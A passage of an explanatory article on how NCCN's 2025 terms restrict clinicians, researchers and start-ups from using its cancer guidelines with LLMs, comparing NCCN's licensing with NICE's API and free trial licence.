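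Under the 2025 terms, a clinician who pastes a page of the colon guideline into a general chatbot breaks the agreement, even if the question is about a single patient and no one is paid. The exception for clinical use lets clinicians "access and view" the content to support care, which doesn't obviously include giving it to another company's software. NCCN can block a user's account for breaking the terms. It may be unlikely to notice one pasted page, but a hospital that encouraged the practice would take a larger risk. The pasted text may also lack the arrows and footnotes that determine which patients it applies to.

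The clinician can describe the case to the chatbot without pasting anything, then check the reply in the Navigator. However, NCCN's chat or a licensed product is better for finding the current recommendation.

Researchers need permission too, because the clause covers testing as well as commercial use. Repeating the study by Zhang and colleagues, who turned 69 guidelines into test questions, would require a written agreement before starting. NCCN generally charges nothing for non-commercial permission, so cost may not be the main obstacle. The larger problem is that NCCN decides who may use its text to test AI and now has its own AI product. It can ask users for examples of how they have used the content and order them to stop any use it finds unacceptable. Researchers should therefore settle in advance whether they can publish unfavorable results and share their test questions with other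 teams. They should also record which version they used, since NCCN supplies older versions only on request and for certain purposes, such as articles and legal cases.

A start-up needs a licence before it builds even a prototype from the guidelines. NCCN doesn't publish its prices. For commercial materials that cite the guidelines, the fee depends on the expected number of viewers or copies, the number of guidelines and whether the licence covers one project or a full year. NCCN may price AI products differently. The agreement also forbids modifying the content or presenting a modified version as based on NCCN's, so a start-up can't avoid needing a licence by rewriting the recommendations. A start-up that can't get its own licence could ask to build on a licensed company's product.

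Despite these terms, independent developers built MCP servers for the guidelines before NCCN announced its own. One of them, gscfwid's *NCCN Guidelines MCP Server*, gives an LLM text from individual pages of the PDFs. Another developer adapted that project and added a prominent warning that NCCN prohibits AI use without a written agreement (Pkg Stats' *nccn-mcp-server*). According to the warning, the software is only for personal research and evaluation, and users must not deploy it in a clinic without a licence from NCCN.

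That is good advice, but the developer can't authorize personal research on NCCN's behalf, and the 2025 clause has no exception for it. The code's open-source licence doesn't cover the guidelines. Before approving any "NCCN" connection, a hospital should confirm with NCCN that it is official.

### Control or open access

NCCN's first argument for controlling how other software uses its guidelines is accuracy. Outsiders who convert the PDFs into data make mistakes, as Geiger acknowledged about his own prototype. Readers who see a wrong regimen under NCCN's name may blame NCCN, and a patient could receive the wrong treatment. A licence lets NCCN require testing before release, as it did with OpenEvidence.

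But these mistakes come largely from the PDF format. Geiger argues that guideline organizations should publish structured data alongside the PDF. If NCCN's staff have already built and checked such data for the chat, sharing it would prevent many of the errors that the licence is meant to control. Errors in the LLM's wording would remain, which is a good reason to require testing of products used in patient care.

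A stronger argument is that the guidelines change. NCCN can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and an application could go on recommending a regimen long after the panel had removed it. NCCN's permissions agreements let it treat outdated material as a breach. But it could put the same condition in a free licence, so the need for current content justifies registration and update rules more than it justifies fees.

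The guidelines also cost money to maintain. Member institutions' dues cover the writing, so losing licence fees would not directly stop the panels' work, but the fees could help pay for structuring the data, running servers and checking licensees' products. It seems reasonable for insurers and software companies that profit from the content to contribute. Outsiders can't judge whether the fees are proportionate because NCCN doesn't publish its prices or the cost of the data work.

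The case for opening the guidelines is strongest in research, because independent teams could test NCCN's chat sooner if they didn't have to negotiate for the text. Open data would also help small companies compete with those that already have licences. Geiger suggests record systems that recommend a missing test or warn a doctor who departs from the guideline. A small clinic could use such a warning before sending a claim to an insurer whose software may already include NCCN's compendium.

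NCCN once committed to something close to this in an undated pledge on a US government website, which said it would allow technology to take in its content "for use by all stakeholders". The pledge didn't say that the content would be free or that anyone could use it without a licence, and NCCN made it when the main concern was connecting health record systems, not LLMs.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body that writes guidance for the health service, gives developers wide access to its guidance but keeps control over its use. It supplies all its guidance in machine-readable formats through an API, which is free within the UK and available for a fee overseas. Although NICE is publicly funded, its open licence doesn't cover AI use, which requires a signed agreement (NICE). Users who store copies of the guidance must normally refresh them at least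 once a day or once a week, depending on the type of content, and immediately if NICE asks.

NICE can afford free access more easily because taxpayers fund it. But it also offers developers in the UK and overseas a free three-month licence to find out whether a product is feasible. NCCN could offer a similar licence for AI research and prototypes, banning use in patient care and guaranteeing that researchers may publish their findings. It would give up little income, since it already waives most fees for non-commercial use, and it could still charge companies once they had a product to sell.
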